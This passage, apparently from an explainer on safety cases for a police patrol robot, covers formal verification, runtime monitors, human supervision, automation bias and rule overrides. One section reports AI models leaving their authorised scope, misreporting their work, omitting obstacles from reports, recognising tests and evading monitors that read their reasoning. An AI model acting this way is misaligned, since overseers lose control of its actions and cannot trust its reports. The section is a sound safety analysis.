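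Such a check can find faults that testers would easily miss. Suppose one plan lets the robot cross the marked floor if crossing takes less than three seconds, and another makes it halt whenever it loses its radio link. Each plan is sensible on its own, but if the link fails while the robot is crossing, it halts in front of the exit and stays there. Testers would find this fault only if they cut the link during the crossing, whereas the checker tries every moment in the model.

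Engineers can also check the program itself instead of a model of it. This is much slower, but it removes the risk that the model differs from the program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends Agent Java PathFinder, a checker that examines the code the agent will later run. Engineers run the check before deployment, so it doesn't slow the robot down. The paper also suggests translating the logical properties into ordinary language, so that people without mathematical training can confirm that they match the requirements. A police oversight board could then read what the engineers had proved.

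The developer has to plan from the start how to show that the system follows its rules. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that symbolic components, such as rational agents, make a system's executive decisions so that engineers can verify them. If one large learned model controls the wheels directly from video, there is no separate decision-making component to check.

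To extend the approach to several machines, Dennis and colleagues check one agent at a time, under stated assumptions about the others, and then combine the results by logical deduction. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) proposes modelling the human supervisor as well as the robot and its surroundings, with probabilities for what each will do next. This would give the probability that the robot breaks a rule, but the calculation needs a realistic figure for how often the supervisor reacts in time.

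### A proof on a grid

A small example shows how much of a safety claim can be proved. Winfield and colleagues built a robot with a "consequence engine", a component that simulates each available action and chooses one by its likely results. The robot had to reach a target without falling into a hole, while other small robots stood in for humans walking towards the hole. It normally avoided collisions, but it could approach a "human" to divert them. The suggested scores were 0 for a safe outcome, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall.

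In the physical trials, the robot diverted a single "human" every time. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in only 9%.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the experiment as a program on a five-by-five grid, because the checker needed a finite number of states. They proved that the robot always reached its target. They could not prove that no human ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach. They did prove the narrower claim that if the robot believed a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never came to believe that the human had fallen in.

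Even the narrower result depended on an accident of the setup. With two humans in danger at once, the robot should sometimes have had to abandon one it could have reached. This never happened, because the robot always moved first to the same far corner, and the hole then lay between it and one of the humans. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have differed if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares. An assessor who saw only the proved formula could easily overestimate how far it applies.

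### Wrong perception, vague law and missing rules

A proof about an agent's beliefs is only as useful as those beliefs are accurate. If the patrol robot's detector misses a man lying on the floor, the agent believes that nobody is within a metre, and the robot can run into him without violating the proven property. People can also cause such errors deliberately. In *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, Colledanchise (2021) replaced a real fire extinguisher with a printed picture of one, and a commercial image-recognition service labelled the picture a fire extinguisher with a score of 94%. An arsonist could deceive a surveillance robot in this way without touching its software.

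The error is more dangerous when the robot has a weapon. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a bystander reports airsoft players practising in an abandoned building to the police for trespassing. An officer sends in a reconnaissance drone, which finds a woman shooting at a man. The drone fires its Taser at her, although her gun is a toy and nobody is in danger.

Suppose the drone's rule permitted the Taser only against someone who was shooting at another person. A model checker could confirm that the program fires only when it detects such an attack, but the woman would still be hurt, because the program classified the game as a real attack. A better detector might help, but Colledanchise points out that toy guns deceive people too, and cites three Swedish police officers who shot dead a disabled man carrying one. Requiring an officer's approval would therefore not remove the risk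 either. A proof also covers only the rules that somebody wrote down, and the drone had no rule requiring it to give a warning or look for signs of a game.

Legal rules pose a different difficulty because many contain words such as "reasonable" that sensors cannot measure. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) tries to derive guidance for ground robots from American law. It concerns people defending themselves against robots and does not propose that robots use force. In general, a person may use force if they reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent and if their response is proportionate. A robot is property and has no right to protect itself, so destroying it may be a proportionate response even to a fairly minor threat.

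"Reasonable belief" is the hard part, because a reasonable belief can still be wrong, and courts may take account of a person's past, such as a history of abuse. Zhu and colleagues describe a tired person walking home alone at night while a robot travels quietly behind at a constant, safe distance. The robot is keeping to its distance rule, but the person may be entitled to hit it. The patrol robot could frighten somebody in the same way, because its rules allow it to follow people. No single distance would solve this, since three metres may reassure one person and alarm another.

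Courts can judge people partly by shared habits. In one American case, a man who had kicked someone regained his right to self-defence by stepping back, because people widely understand a step back as leaving the fight. Zhu and colleagues find no comparable habits for robots. In an experiment they cite, people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly but trusted a human more when the human approached slowly, so copying human manners may not work. Engineers could train a model to predict which movements people find threatening and use its output as a rulebook score. But a proof that the system follows the rulebook would cover only the model's estimate of a threat, and a court could disagree with that estimate.

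Zhu and colleagues recommend, among other things, that companies state publicly that a person's physical well-being always counts for more than the robot's, even if the robot is destroyed. This recommendation does translate well into a ranking, because engineers can put "do not injure anyone" above "avoid damage to the robot" and check that the program keeps that order.

### Monitors with a trusted fallback

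Engineers can't prove much about a large learned controller, but they can limit what it can do. In the Simplex pattern, a robot has two controllers. The advanced one, which may be a learned model, drives in ordinary conditions. The other can only bring the robot to a safe state, and it is simple enough for engineers to verify. A runtime monitor switches to the simple controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the robot within its rules. Engineers then need to trust the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but not the advanced one.

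When the patrol robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, the monitor must switch controllers while a standing person is still 2.35 metres away, or while a walking person is still almost 4.5 metres away. On a busy concourse someone will nearly always be that close, so the robot would hardly move.

One remedy is to drive more slowly. At 0.5 metres per second, with the same reaction time and brakes, the robot stops in about 0.3 metres and 0.7 seconds. The monitor can then wait until a standing person is 1.3 metres away, or a walking person 2.4 metres away, before braking. It still can't stop people from walking up to a stationary robot, so a more sensible rule for it to enforce is that the robot never moves closer to anyone who is within a metre. Censi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between collisions a car causes and collisions others cause.

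The pattern also assumes that the fallback is safe wherever the robot is. Zhu and colleagues imagine a legged robot that bumps into someone at a blind corner. It can no longer keep its programmed distance from the person, so it enters its safe mode and sits down. The person is already startled and doesn't understand the movement, so they feel more threatened.

Monitors can detect some problems even when the system breaks no rule. In another of Colledanchise's examples, thieves keep placing cardboard boxes in front of a delivery robot until its detours take it into an alley, where they steal it. The robot avoids every obstacle correctly, but a monitor with a timer would detect that it had not reached its destination in the expected time and could alert a supervisor.

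Colledanchise also recommends arranging a robot's behaviours in layers, with protective ones above the tasks that users set. Users should not be able to change or see the protective layer. Preventing changes makes sense for the patrol robot's distance limit, but hiding the limit is harder to defend in a police robot, because the public and the courts may need to know what it was.

### Testing learned models

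If a learned model interprets a written rule such as "never block an exit", engineers have no plan or formula to check, so they have to test what the model does. For the patrol robot, testers might prepare 500 scenes near doors, half where stopping would block an exit and half where it would be harmless. They need the harmless scenes because a model that refused to stop near any door would never break the rule, but it could not guard an entrance. They should also reword the rule and vary the scenes, in case the model responds to a familiar phrase or picture instead of the blocked door.

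Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test models that may steer robots, largely by asking them to judge situations described in words or shown in pictures. The company has also experimented with "robot constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language given to the model as instructions. The benchmarks can show whether a model recognises a dangerous act, but they give weaker evidence about how a robot will act, since a model might correctly say that a queue has made a door unusable and still park the robot beside that door.

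Much of the newest evidence on whether AI systems stay within written limits comes from software agents, which have no physical body. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in production, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Zero cases in *n* trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*, and the result applies only to the kind of task OpenAI chose.

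The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result. It found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes left its authorised scope in simulated security exercises, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, the model did so after explicit instructions that anything not listed was out of bounds. It sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or not expressly forbidden. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Even so, the two results suggest that a model can keep to its limits perfectly in one test and still break them in another.

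In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and in some of them it did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself, but it failed the model despite having a commercial reason to pass it.

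OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The new model also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

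A model that can tell a test from real work may follow its rules only in the test, which weakens the evidence from every score. Trials of the patrol robot have a similar problem when volunteers know they are in a trial and behave unnaturally, but the developer can recruit others. With a learned model, testers can make the scenes more realistic, but they may not know whether they have succeeded. They can also compare the test results with logs of ordinary shifts. If the robot stopped in front of exits in 1% of the test scenes but in 5% of similar situations at work, the assessor should stop relying on the test.

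## How much safety does a human supervisor add?

Even a thoroughly tested patrol robot will sometimes break a rule, or obey one and still put someone in danger. The developer's safety case relies on the supervisor to catch some of these errors, especially to support its claim that the robot doesn't spray anyone by mistake. But supervisors also miss errors and sometimes interrupt a machine that is behaving correctly. An assessor needs to know how often each happens before giving the supervisor any credit in the safety case.

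### Five things a supervisor has to do

To prevent an accident, the supervisor must notice the problem, understand it, decide to intervene, act in time and have the authority to do so. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out similar conditions in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight that grew out of a 2025 seminar of psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists.

Supervisors can notice a danger only if information about it reaches them. If a pillar hides a passenger from the robot's camera, it also hides the passenger from a supervisor watching the same video. Even when the danger is on the screen, the supervisor may be looking elsewhere, because people are bad at staying alert through long periods when nothing happens.

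Supervisors may also misread what they see. A robot standing in front of an exit may have a fault, or it may have moved aside for a stretcher. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify intervening. Experience, expectations and the perceived consequences of a mistake all affect where people set that threshold.

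A supervisor who understands the problem may still hesitate to intervene. Someone who stopped the robot needlessly twice last week, and had to explain it to the duty commander, will probably wait longer the third time. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting a machine's output quickly.

The supervisor then has to act before the harm occurs, over a radio link that adds delay and with a login that permits the action. Supervision can also fail when responsibility is unclear. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

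A supervisor who succeeds at each of the five steps 90% of the time, given success at the earlier steps, prevents only 59% (0.9⁵) of the errors.

### When a supervisor makes things worse

Suppose the robot errs in a share *f* of its decisions. The supervisor corrects a share *d* of those errors, but wrongly overrides a share *w* of the robot's correct decisions. The final error rate is:

*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)*w*

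The first term is the errors that the supervisor fails to correct, and the second is the errors that the supervisor introduces. For 100,000 decisions, with *f* = 1% and *d* = 60%, the results are:

| | No supervisor | *w* = 0.5% | *w* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errors that remain | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overridden | 0 | 495 | 990 |
| Total errors | 1,000 | 895 | 1,390 |
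| Final error rate | 1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The robot makes 99 correct decisions for every wrong one. A supervisor who corrects 60% of its errors but wrongly overrides 1% of its correct decisions would add more errors than they remove, because they have far more opportunities to spoil a correct decision than to fix a wrong one.

The supervisor reduces the number of errors only if *w* is less than *fd*/(1 − *f*), which is about 0.6% here. If engineers improve the robot until it errs in 0.1% of its decisions, the limit falls to 0.06%. A supervisor who used to reduce errors may therefore increase them once the robot improves, even if the supervisor is as careful as before.

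Counting errors gives them all equal weight, but some are usually much worse than others. An unnecessary stop on an empty concourse wastes a few seconds, while a collision that isn't prevented may break someone's hip. In the last column, the supervisor prevents 600 errors and causes 990, so supervision is worthwhile if a prevented error would, on average, have done more than 1.65 times as much harm as a wrong override. The assessor should therefore calculate *d* and *w* separately for each function, since a wrong stop in a doorway during an evacuation could be worse than most of the errors that stopping prevents.

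The two rates also depend on each other. A supervisor who presses the stop button at the slightest doubt will catch more errors but also interrupt more correct actions. Better video or training might improve both rates, but telling the supervisor to "be more careful" may only replace missed errors with unnecessary stops.

Both rates are hard to measure. By the 3/*n* rule, assessors would need about 500 correct decisions without a wrong override to show that *w* is below 0.6%. To measure *d*, they need errors, and a robot with a 1% error rate makes only about one per hundred decisions. They can plant extra errors in a drill, but a supervisor who sees an error every few minutes is probably more alert than one who hasn't seen any all week, so the drill would overstate *d*.

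### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Green (2022) reviews the evidence in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The patrol robot's supervisor would make this error by ignoring a man on the floor because no alarm had sounded. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice despite contrary evidence. The supervisor would make this error by approving the spray because the screen had labelled an umbrella a weapon.

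Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both kinds of error in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid, and others had only the instruments. Participants with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. They did worse on the monitoring task than participants without the aid.

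A more recent experiment suggests that training doesn't solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues, in a 2025 preprint, gave six written medical cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. All could consult a language model's diagnostic suggestions, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered suggestions, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The size of the effect may not carry over to a control room, because diagnosing written cases is very different from supervising live video, though the physicians had more time to think than a supervisor would.

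Police officers can also trust a computer too much. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. The officers were supposed to check the matches and did not have to follow them.

American judges err in the opposite direction, often overriding algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial. According to the studies Green cites, these overrides have raised detention rates, and judges have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In the formula, the London officers had a low *d* and the judges had a high *w*. Urging people to override more often would help with the first problem but worsen the second.

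Supervision can also weaken the skills it depends on. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid for pointing out growths. In examinations done without the aid, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the decline. If the effect is real, a supervisor who rarely steers the patrol robot may steer it less well when they have to take over.

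Some evidence points the other way. Green notes an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. For the spray, a control panel could show the supervisor the video and prompt them to judge whether force is justified before it displays the robot's assessment. This would take time, which the supervisor might not have during an attack.

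### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and behind the wheel sat an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software repeatedly changed its classification of her, never identified her as a pedestrian and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside marked crossings. The software registered that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Because the system was prone to false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, so the car sounded its alert only 0.2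 seconds before it hit her.

The operator had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and having no adequate way to deal with their complacency. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

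The design relied on the operator most when she was least able to help. During the one-second delay, the software left her to prevent the collision but did not warn her of it. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact is too late to help even a driver with both hands on the wheel. She had to notice the danger unaided, after many uneventful hours in which the software had mostly driven well.

One accident cannot show how often supervision fails, because nobody records most of the times an operator brakes in time. But Uber had a trained operator in the car, so the accident does show that writing "a trained operator monitors the vehicle" in a safety case is not enough on its own.

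### The time it takes to take over

Even an attentive supervisor needs time to understand a situation and regain control. The SACE guidance noted that drivers of automated cars needed around 35 seconds to steady the steering. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results for remotely supervised ships. In first experiments with highly automated inland vessels, researchers found that takeovers could be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. A 2025 survey about conventional merchant ships estimated several minutes, partly because the person in charge may have to walk to the controls.

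Workload also affects how well people supervise. In a controlled study from 2024, operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels than when they supervised one. The outcome also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond. Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration in which one operator reliably supervised several vessels under realistic conditions. A police force that plans to have one supervisor for ten patrol robots should not assume that results from a trial with one supervisor per robot still apply.

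At 1.5 metres per second, the patrol robot travels 30 metres in 20 seconds. The supervisor can press a stop button much faster than that, but may well need the full 20 seconds to take over, which involves working out where the robot is and steering it. The robot therefore needs to keep itself and everyone around it safe until the supervisor is ready.

The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has drafted a code for autonomous ships that covers this interval. Under the draft, a ship that leaves the conditions it was designed for must notify its operator and enter a predefined fallback state. The operator must be able to override the navigation system at any time, and the system may not change the voyage plan without approval.

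Christensen and colleagues built a system to control a boat between an alert and the operator's takeover. When an alert occurs, software marks the open water in a camera image and draws up to 15 short, straight paths across it. A vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, then picks one path or keeps the boat where it is. The boat follows the path at one knot until the operator takes over with a joystick. The model can choose only from these options, so a bad choice can at worst send the boat slowly along a path that the software has already marked as open water.

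The researchers tested the system on 40 harbour scenes with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. They used an image generator to add the fires and signs to real photographs. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. The best model chose an acceptable option in 68% of scenes, compared with 50% for always keeping to the right and 45% for always staying put. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap, so the advantage is uncertain. The models were better at describing a hazard than at choosing a path away from it, and they performed worst on diver's flags and distant swimmers, which take up little of the image.

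In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the path the model chose took the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, while holding course brought it 4.3 metres closer. The whole sequence also worked in five runs on a real boat, with a researcher triggering the alert by hand. But the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and an operator might already have taken over by then. Faster models took under ten seconds, and their descriptions of the scene were only slightly worse.

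An assessor should also ask what "immediate override" means in practice. With the joystick, the operator's input was at first added to the autopilot's command at half weight, and the operator gained full control over a short phase-in period. The researchers chose this to smooth the transition and let the autopilot resume if the signal dropped out. The delay is probably harmless on a slow boat, but a supervisor trying to pull the patrol robot away from a child would want full control at once.

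A patrol robot with an unreliable detector could likewise choose from a few approved actions, such as moving slowly to the nearest wall, and the supervisor could interrupt it at any point.

### When is an override worth its cost?

Taking over also has drawbacks, such as the demand on the supervisor's attention and the risk of a clumsy transition. Banik and Hovakimyan published two closely related mathematical models of this trade-off in 2026, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* and *Flip-Team*. In each, either the human or the machine is in control at any moment, and both aim to keep the model's total cost low.

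Suppose the machine is in control, and human control would reduce future costs by *D*. Switching costs the human *h*, and it costs the machine *a* to request a handover. If the machine has made no request, an attempt by the human to take over works with probability *p*. If both want the handover, it always works. Measured against the future cost of human control, the options cost:

- Leave the machine in control: *D*
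- Override without a request from the machine: *h* + (1 − *p*)*D*
- Hand over by agreement: *h* + *a*

The override has a lower expected loss than leaving the machine alone if *pD* is greater than *h*, and a lower expected loss than an agreed handover if (1 − *p*)*D* is less than *a*. Both can be true only if *p* is greater than *h*/(*h* + *a*).

With *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. Let *D* be 0.55. If the override works 80% of the time, its cost is 0.41, lower than 0.5 for an agreed handover and 0.55 for doing nothing. If it works only half the time, its cost is 0.575, the highest of the three, because the human bears the full switching cost even when the override fails.

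The two papers use the same formula, but *p* means something different in each. In *Flip-Team*, it is the probability that an attempted override succeeds, which depends on factors such as interface delay. In *Principled Authority Switching*, it is the probability that the human uses the override, so a tired or overly trusting supervisor has a low *p*. To raise *p*, a police force would repair the radio link in the first case, and alert the supervisor or make intervention easier in the second.

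Overriding can be the best choice only if *p* passes the threshold, but passing it is not enough. In one *Flip-Team* simulation with a threshold of 0.636, overriding became the best choice only when *p* reached about 0.68. When *p* was 0.9, overriding was the best choice in 32 of 40 time steps.

*Principled Authority Switching* also compares rules for switching control between human and machine in a simulated drone descending to a target height. Keeping the machine in control throughout scored 45.6 (lower is better), keeping the human in control scored 43.2, and the optimal switching policy scored 40.5. The optimal policy's score was therefore 11% lower than the machine's and 6% lower than the human's, although the paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 47% and 35%. A simple rule that called in the human whenever the drone was too far off target scored 55.3, which was worse than never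 calling the human. This result matters for the design of the patrol robot's alarms, because "alert the supervisor whenever something looks wrong" is a rule of the same kind.

Neither paper tested real people. Banik and Hovakimyan assigned the simulated human's skill, costs and attentiveness themselves, so the results show how these quantities interact, but a police force can't use them to work out how much safety its own supervisors add. The models also give the human and the machine the same goal, so they don't cover a supervisor who misuses an override.

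### Green's argument against oversight rules

If supervision is this unreliable, laws that require it may do more harm than good. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasised that officials kept their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches. An agency can get round a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Officials with discretion often use it badly. None of the seven policies that require "meaningful" involvement defines the term, and the explanations they recommend can make people trust wrong outputs more.

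Green's second argument is that such rules make bad systems acceptable. An agency that would otherwise struggle to defend an unreliable algorithm can promise that a human will check it. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk-assessment algorithm in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the algorithm. Green points out that this is contradictory, because if the algorithm isn't allowed to change any sentences, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change them, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's worries about its accuracy.

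The rules also shift blame towards the people with the least power over the system. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed the officers. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "a horrible investigation". Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to use and supply the system. In the Uber case, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

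A police force could do the same with the patrol robot. It could buy a robot with a poor detector, assure the public that a trained officer approves every use of the spray, and discipline the officer when the robot sprays the wrong person.

Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win approval in a public review before they use it. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. He argues that if officials don't trust a system without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

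The argument is strongest for the spray, where a person judges a machine's recommendation about another person, as in most of the studies Green cites. It is weaker for a stop command, because a supervisor can see that the robot is about to roll over someone's foot without being better than the robot at prediction. Green also relies heavily on the finding that people override badly on average, but a police force could select, train and test its supervisors, and equip them better than the average laboratory participant. Green acknowledges that whether this would be enough is an empirical question, and his proposal would require the force to answer it before using the robot.

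### Can oversight be made effective?

Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that poorly designed oversight can become symbolic and turn individual overseers into scapegoats. In response, they count oversight as effective only if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this definition, a supervisor with *w* = 1% in the example above does not provide effective oversight if all errors are equally harmful.

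They also spread responsibility beyond the person at the screen. Real-time overseers correct individual actions, systemic overseers look for patterns and redesign or retrain the system, and compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. If the patrol robot's supervisor has to stop it in front of the same exit every evening, a systemic overseer should fix the map. This partly addresses Green's point about blame, because it gives a named person with power over the design a duty to act. The framework includes a template in which an organisation records who monitors what, who can intervene and how.

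Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it exposed unclear roles and hidden dependencies. They did not test whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents. They concede that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need limits built in before deployment.

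Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into law. According to the European Commission's published text, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and remain aware of automation bias. Gaube and colleagues interpret the article as using oversight to address risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. This partly answers Green's objection, because developers can't use a supervisor as an excuse for neglecting the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy. Article 14's duties begin in December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

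Compliance with oversight requirements is hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are still no clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when overseers understand a system well enough. Being aware of a bias also doesn't ensure that people resist it, as the trained physicians in the 2025 experiment showed. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The manufacturer of a patrol robot can use the manual to warn supervisors about automation bias, but the police force decides how many robots each supervisor watches and how long their shifts last.

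For certain biometric identifications, Article 14 of the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It exempts law enforcement where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

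## What happens to a safety assessment when the rules can be changed or set aside?

The evidence in the patrol robot's safety case comes from a robot that kept one metre away from people and could not spray anyone without a supervisor's approval. If the duty commander suspends one of these rules, or the manufacturer rewrites it, the evidence may no longer describe the robot on the concourse. The full argument has three premises:

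1. The evidence concerns a system that operates under a particular rule set.
2. Some party can change or suspend those rules.
3. The amount of harm the system causes depends on its rules.

If all three are true, the safety case must also cover that party's conduct for the evidence to show that the system is safe in use.

### How well do the premises hold?

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the rules. If the manufacturer cuts the minimum distance from one metre to half a metre, the braking tests remain valid, because the robot still needs 1.35 metres to stop at full speed. The engineers only have to recalculate the range at which it must detect a standing person, which falls from 2.35 metres to 1.85. But the staged encounters took place under the one-metre rule, so they don't show what happens at half a metre, where a passenger can easily trip over the robot.

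Someone can change nearly any rule in software. Hardware limits are more durable, because no commander can authorise a robot to spray people if it carries no spray. But an owner can add equipment, as the Dallas police did when they attached an explosive to a bomb-disposal robot. The power to change rules or equipment does harm only when someone uses it, so an assessor needs to know how often the people who hold it are likely to use it, and for what.

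A developer who wants to avoid the conclusion could try to show that the rules make little difference. If the robot weighed eight kilograms, moved at a slow walk and carried no spray, the developer could switch off every software rule, repeat the tests and perhaps find that it still couldn't seriously injure anyone. The commander's conduct would then matter much less. This won't work for a robot with an irritant spray, because it could spray a child at close range with the rules off.

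A safety case is incomplete if it describes the robot in detail but leaves out the people who can change its rules. This doesn't imply that the robot is unsafe or that nobody should be able to override it, since a commander who keeps passengers out of a smoke-filled corridor may save lives.

### The objection that every tool can be misused

A critic might ask why a robot's safety case should have to cover its owner's conduct. Kitchen knife makers don't have to predict what murderers will do, and police forces already issue batons and firearms that officers sometimes misuse.

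One answer is that the patrol robot's developer claims the robot is safe because of a rule inside it, which nobody claims about a baton. The safety case says that the robot won't spray anyone by mistake as long as the spray needs approval. Anyone who can delete the approval rule can remove that condition, so a developer who relies on the rule as evidence must also consider the people who control it.

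Safety engineers already plan for some misuse. *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations* (McDermid and Parsons, 2023) recommends that the organisation running a site anticipate as much foreseeable misuse as possible, such as workers "playing chicken" in front of a vehicle. Its examples involve staff near the machine, but a manager giving the machine a dangerous order is just as foreseeable.

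A fleet-wide rule change also differs from ordinary misuse in scale. Suppose a police force has 200 officers, each with a 1% chance of using unlawful force on a given day, independently of the others. On average, two officers do so each day, and the chance that more than ten do so on the same day is less than 1 in 100,000. Now suppose the police force has 200 robots instead, and each day there is a 1% chance that somebody sends them all an update that makes them use unlawful force that day. The average is still two a day, but all 200 robots use unlawful force on about one day in 100, and none do on the other days.

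A police chief who wanted 200 officers to beat demonstrators would need most of them to obey, and any of them could refuse, warn a journalist or testify later. Updating 200 robots to do the same may need only one person with the right credentials. The same kind of update can also correct a dangerous rule in all 200 robots overnight, whereas retraining 200 officers may take months.

### What each kind of override does to the evidence

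A stop command usually weakens the safety case least, because the rules stay the same and the robot does less. The developer still has to show that the robot can stop safely at any moment, including in front of an exit. Stopping also ends any protection the robot provided. McDermid and Parsons point out that removing an autonomous system that detects or suppresses fires increases the risk, which the operator then has to manage with staff or other equipment. If the patrol robot monitors for smoke at night, a person or another device has to do so when the commander takes it out of service.

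During a takeover, proofs about the software's choices no longer apply. The braking tests still apply, as does the evidence about the runtime monitor if the joystick commands pass through it. McDermid and Parsons describe a remote operator who mistakenly steers a vehicle towards another one, and the vehicle avoids the collision by not following the command. They note that remote control may override only some of a machine's functions, and that an operations centre and a hand-held controller may both be able to direct it. The safety case therefore has to specify which protections stay on during a takeover and whose commands take priority.

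The safety assessment also needs evidence about the people who steer the robot. If supervisors steer in 2% of its encounters, a record of 300,000 encounters without an injury includes only about 6,000 in which a person was steering. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound on the injury rate is 1 in 100,000 for all encounters together, but 1 in 2,000 for those with a person steering.

An exception doesn't change the hardware or software, but it permits behaviour that the tests didn't cover. When the commander lets the robot block a corridor for five minutes, safety depends on whether the commander is right about the smoke and whether the exit rule takes effect again on time. Ordinary testing provides little evidence about such cases because they are rare. If one encounter in 1,000 involves an exception, a run of 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance of including none.

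After a rule change, as after retraining a detector, the developer has to justify reusing the old test results. McDermid and Parsons call for an update procedure that covers whole fleets, "mixed" fleets running several versions, and ways to reverse unwanted changes. They also recommend briefing staff when updates change what a machine does. While an update spreads, a supervisor may be watching five robots that keep one metre away and five that keep half a metre away, and may not know which are which.

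### How much harm can exceptions cause?

Even rare exceptions can account for most of the risk. Suppose the patrol robot harms someone in 1 of 100,000 encounters in normal operation. Exceptions occur in 1 of 1,000 encounters, and 5% of those cause harm. These figures are hypothetical. In a million encounters, they give:

- Normal operation: 999,000 × 1/100,000 ≈ 10 people harmed
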